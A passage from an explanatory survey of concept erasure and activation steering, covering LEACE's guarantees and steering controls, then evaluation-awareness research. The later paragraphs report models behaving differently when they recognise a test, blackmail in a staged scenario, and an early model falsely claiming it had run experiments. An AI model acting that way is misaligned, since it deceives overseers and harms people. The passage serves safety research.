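The formula for ablation explains how this can happen. If $a$ and $b$ are two word vectors and $v$ is the gender direction, the distance between them after ablation is given by

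$$\lVert a' - b' \rVert^2 = \lVert a - b \rVert^2 - \big((a-b)\cdot v\big)^2$$

"Nurse" and "receptionist" probably started with similar amounts of the gender direction, so the last term is close to zero and they stay as near to each other as before. Neither is closer to "she" than to "he" any longer, but both are still grouped apart from words like "engineer". Someone who knows the stereotype of a few words in the group can guess the rest. The word pairs captured the explicit part of gender but missed the clustering of words that share a stereotype.

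### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, offers a mathematical guarantee. Researchers fit it on activations that come with a label, and can then apply it to activations without one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, set out exactly what it promises. For a yes-or-no label $Z$, the activations after erasure satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[x' \mid Z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[x' \mid Z = 0]$$

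If the two groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier fitted by minimizing a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, can do better on those data than giving every example the same score. Ablating the exact difference of means makes the averages equal by removing the whole gap between them. LEACE also makes them equal, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations, which should limit the collateral damage.

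LEACE's guarantee applies only to the label it is given. If the label records whether the model was instructed to be sycophantic, LEACE removes the linear trace of that instruction, but traces of sycophancy that arises without the instruction may remain. The guarantee also covers only the data used for fitting, and nonlinear classifiers may still find the information.

He and colleagues found a further gap when the label is associated with something worth keeping. They work with medical images, where a hospital might share a model's activations so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. Here is an invented example with 200 patients and a single number for each:

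| | With a chest tube | Without a chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 patients, value 10 | 20 patients, value 16 |
| No collapsed lung | 20 patients, value 0 | 80 patients, value 6 |

The average is 8 for patients with a tube and 8 for those without, so the condition already holds and LEACE would change nothing. Yet anyone who knows the diagnosis can identify every tube patient, because their value is always 6 lower than other patients' with the same diagnosis. Even without the diagnosis, guessing "tube" for every value above 8 would be right 80% of the time. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers a classifier's loss, not every cut-off a person might try.

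One might hope to equalize the averages overall and within each diagnosis as well. He and colleagues prove that this is impossible without losing the linear signal for the diagnosis. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average activations with and without a collapsed lung, and suppose that the tube makes no difference within either group. If a share $\pi_1$ of tube patients and a share $\pi_0$ of the others have a collapsed lung, the overall gap between tube patients and the rest is

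$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

In the table, $\pi_1 = 0.8$ and $\pi_0 = 0.2$. With these values, the gap is zero only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case the averages no longer distinguish the diagnoses.

In their experiments, activations from four image models still revealed attributes of people in celebrity photographs after erasure, within groups that shared another attribute. The same happened with chest tubes in real X-rays. Their variant of LEACE instead equalizes the averages within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

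These are image models, but character traits have the same structure. If sycophantic answers also tend to be warm, erasing the sycophancy label across a whole dataset may also remove some warmth, yet leave sycophancy detectable among equally warm answers. A developer's choice between the two conditions depends on what the model should keep, which can't be determined from the sycophancy labels alone.

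### Random and unrelated directions as controls

Pushing a model's activations in any direction might change its behaviour, so a steering result needs a comparison with other directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), the steering method that persona vectors build on, against three controls. These were random directions of the same length, directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and, as the most demanding test, directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. Across 109 settings, the real direction moved behaviour the intended way by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls had effects near zero.

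This is good evidence that the contrast data contribute something specific, but that may not be the trait. Shuffling the labels removes the difference in sycophancy between two sets of answers, but it also removes any difference in warmth or length, so a direction for warmth would pass this test too.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives an example of a confound that random controls can't reveal. It subtracted the average effect of five random directions of matched length from the effect of a CAA direction. The standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. A direction that represented only the behaviour should work equally well with either labelling, so this one had apparently picked up the labels as well. It still captured some of the behaviour, since the effect was 5.49 and 4.71 with two other ways of presenting the answers.

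Developers have used such directions in safety testing, mainly to suppress evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should reveal how it would behave otherwise. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, checked this on a model they had trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a program handles) more often when it seemed to be under evaluation. They built the direction from the model as it was before that training, but steering with it still made the trained model behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. The proxy worked well here on a behaviour that had not been used to define the direction.

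Anthropic applied the idea to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that inhibiting these representations led to "modest increases" in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. The model may behave slightly better when it recognises a test, or steering may have disturbed it in some other way.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute then repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open model, in a staged scenario that gives a model the chance to blackmail someone. Gala Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the result. The main directions came from pairs of texts, one describing an evaluation and the other a deployment. The controls came from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a sentence about placing a book on the bottom shelf and the same sentence with "top". The team added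 each direction at every layer and used mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the model still worked.

The bookshelf direction changed the blackmail rate about as much as one built from evaluation and deployment texts. Pushing the model towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while pushing it towards "top shelf" led to none, and its outputs often stated that it was in an evaluation. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because damage of the same size should have roughly the same effect in both directions. Perhaps "top" and "bottom" carry associations with good and bad, or the scenario is so finely balanced that many different directions would change the outcome.

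The random controls in *How Far Can You Steer?* did almost nothing, plausibly because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. Two meaningful sentences, however, differ in something the model does represent, which may connect to many behaviours. Comparing with several meaningful but unrelated contrasts is therefore a harder test than comparing with random directions, and a claim to have suppressed one specific behaviour should pass both. The UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and in use, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

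Researchers can also look inside a model without defining a direction beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language, which another model then compares with what Mythos 5.1 wrote. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that a strategy had won "in my runs", although it could not run anything. The translated activations described inventing a narrative of having run the experiment. Anthropic found this without collecting pairs of honest and fabricated reports. But the tool only produces descriptions, and removing the behaviour would still require examples of it. For character traits such as warmth, Anthropic scored each model's behaviour over about 4,100 automated investigations.
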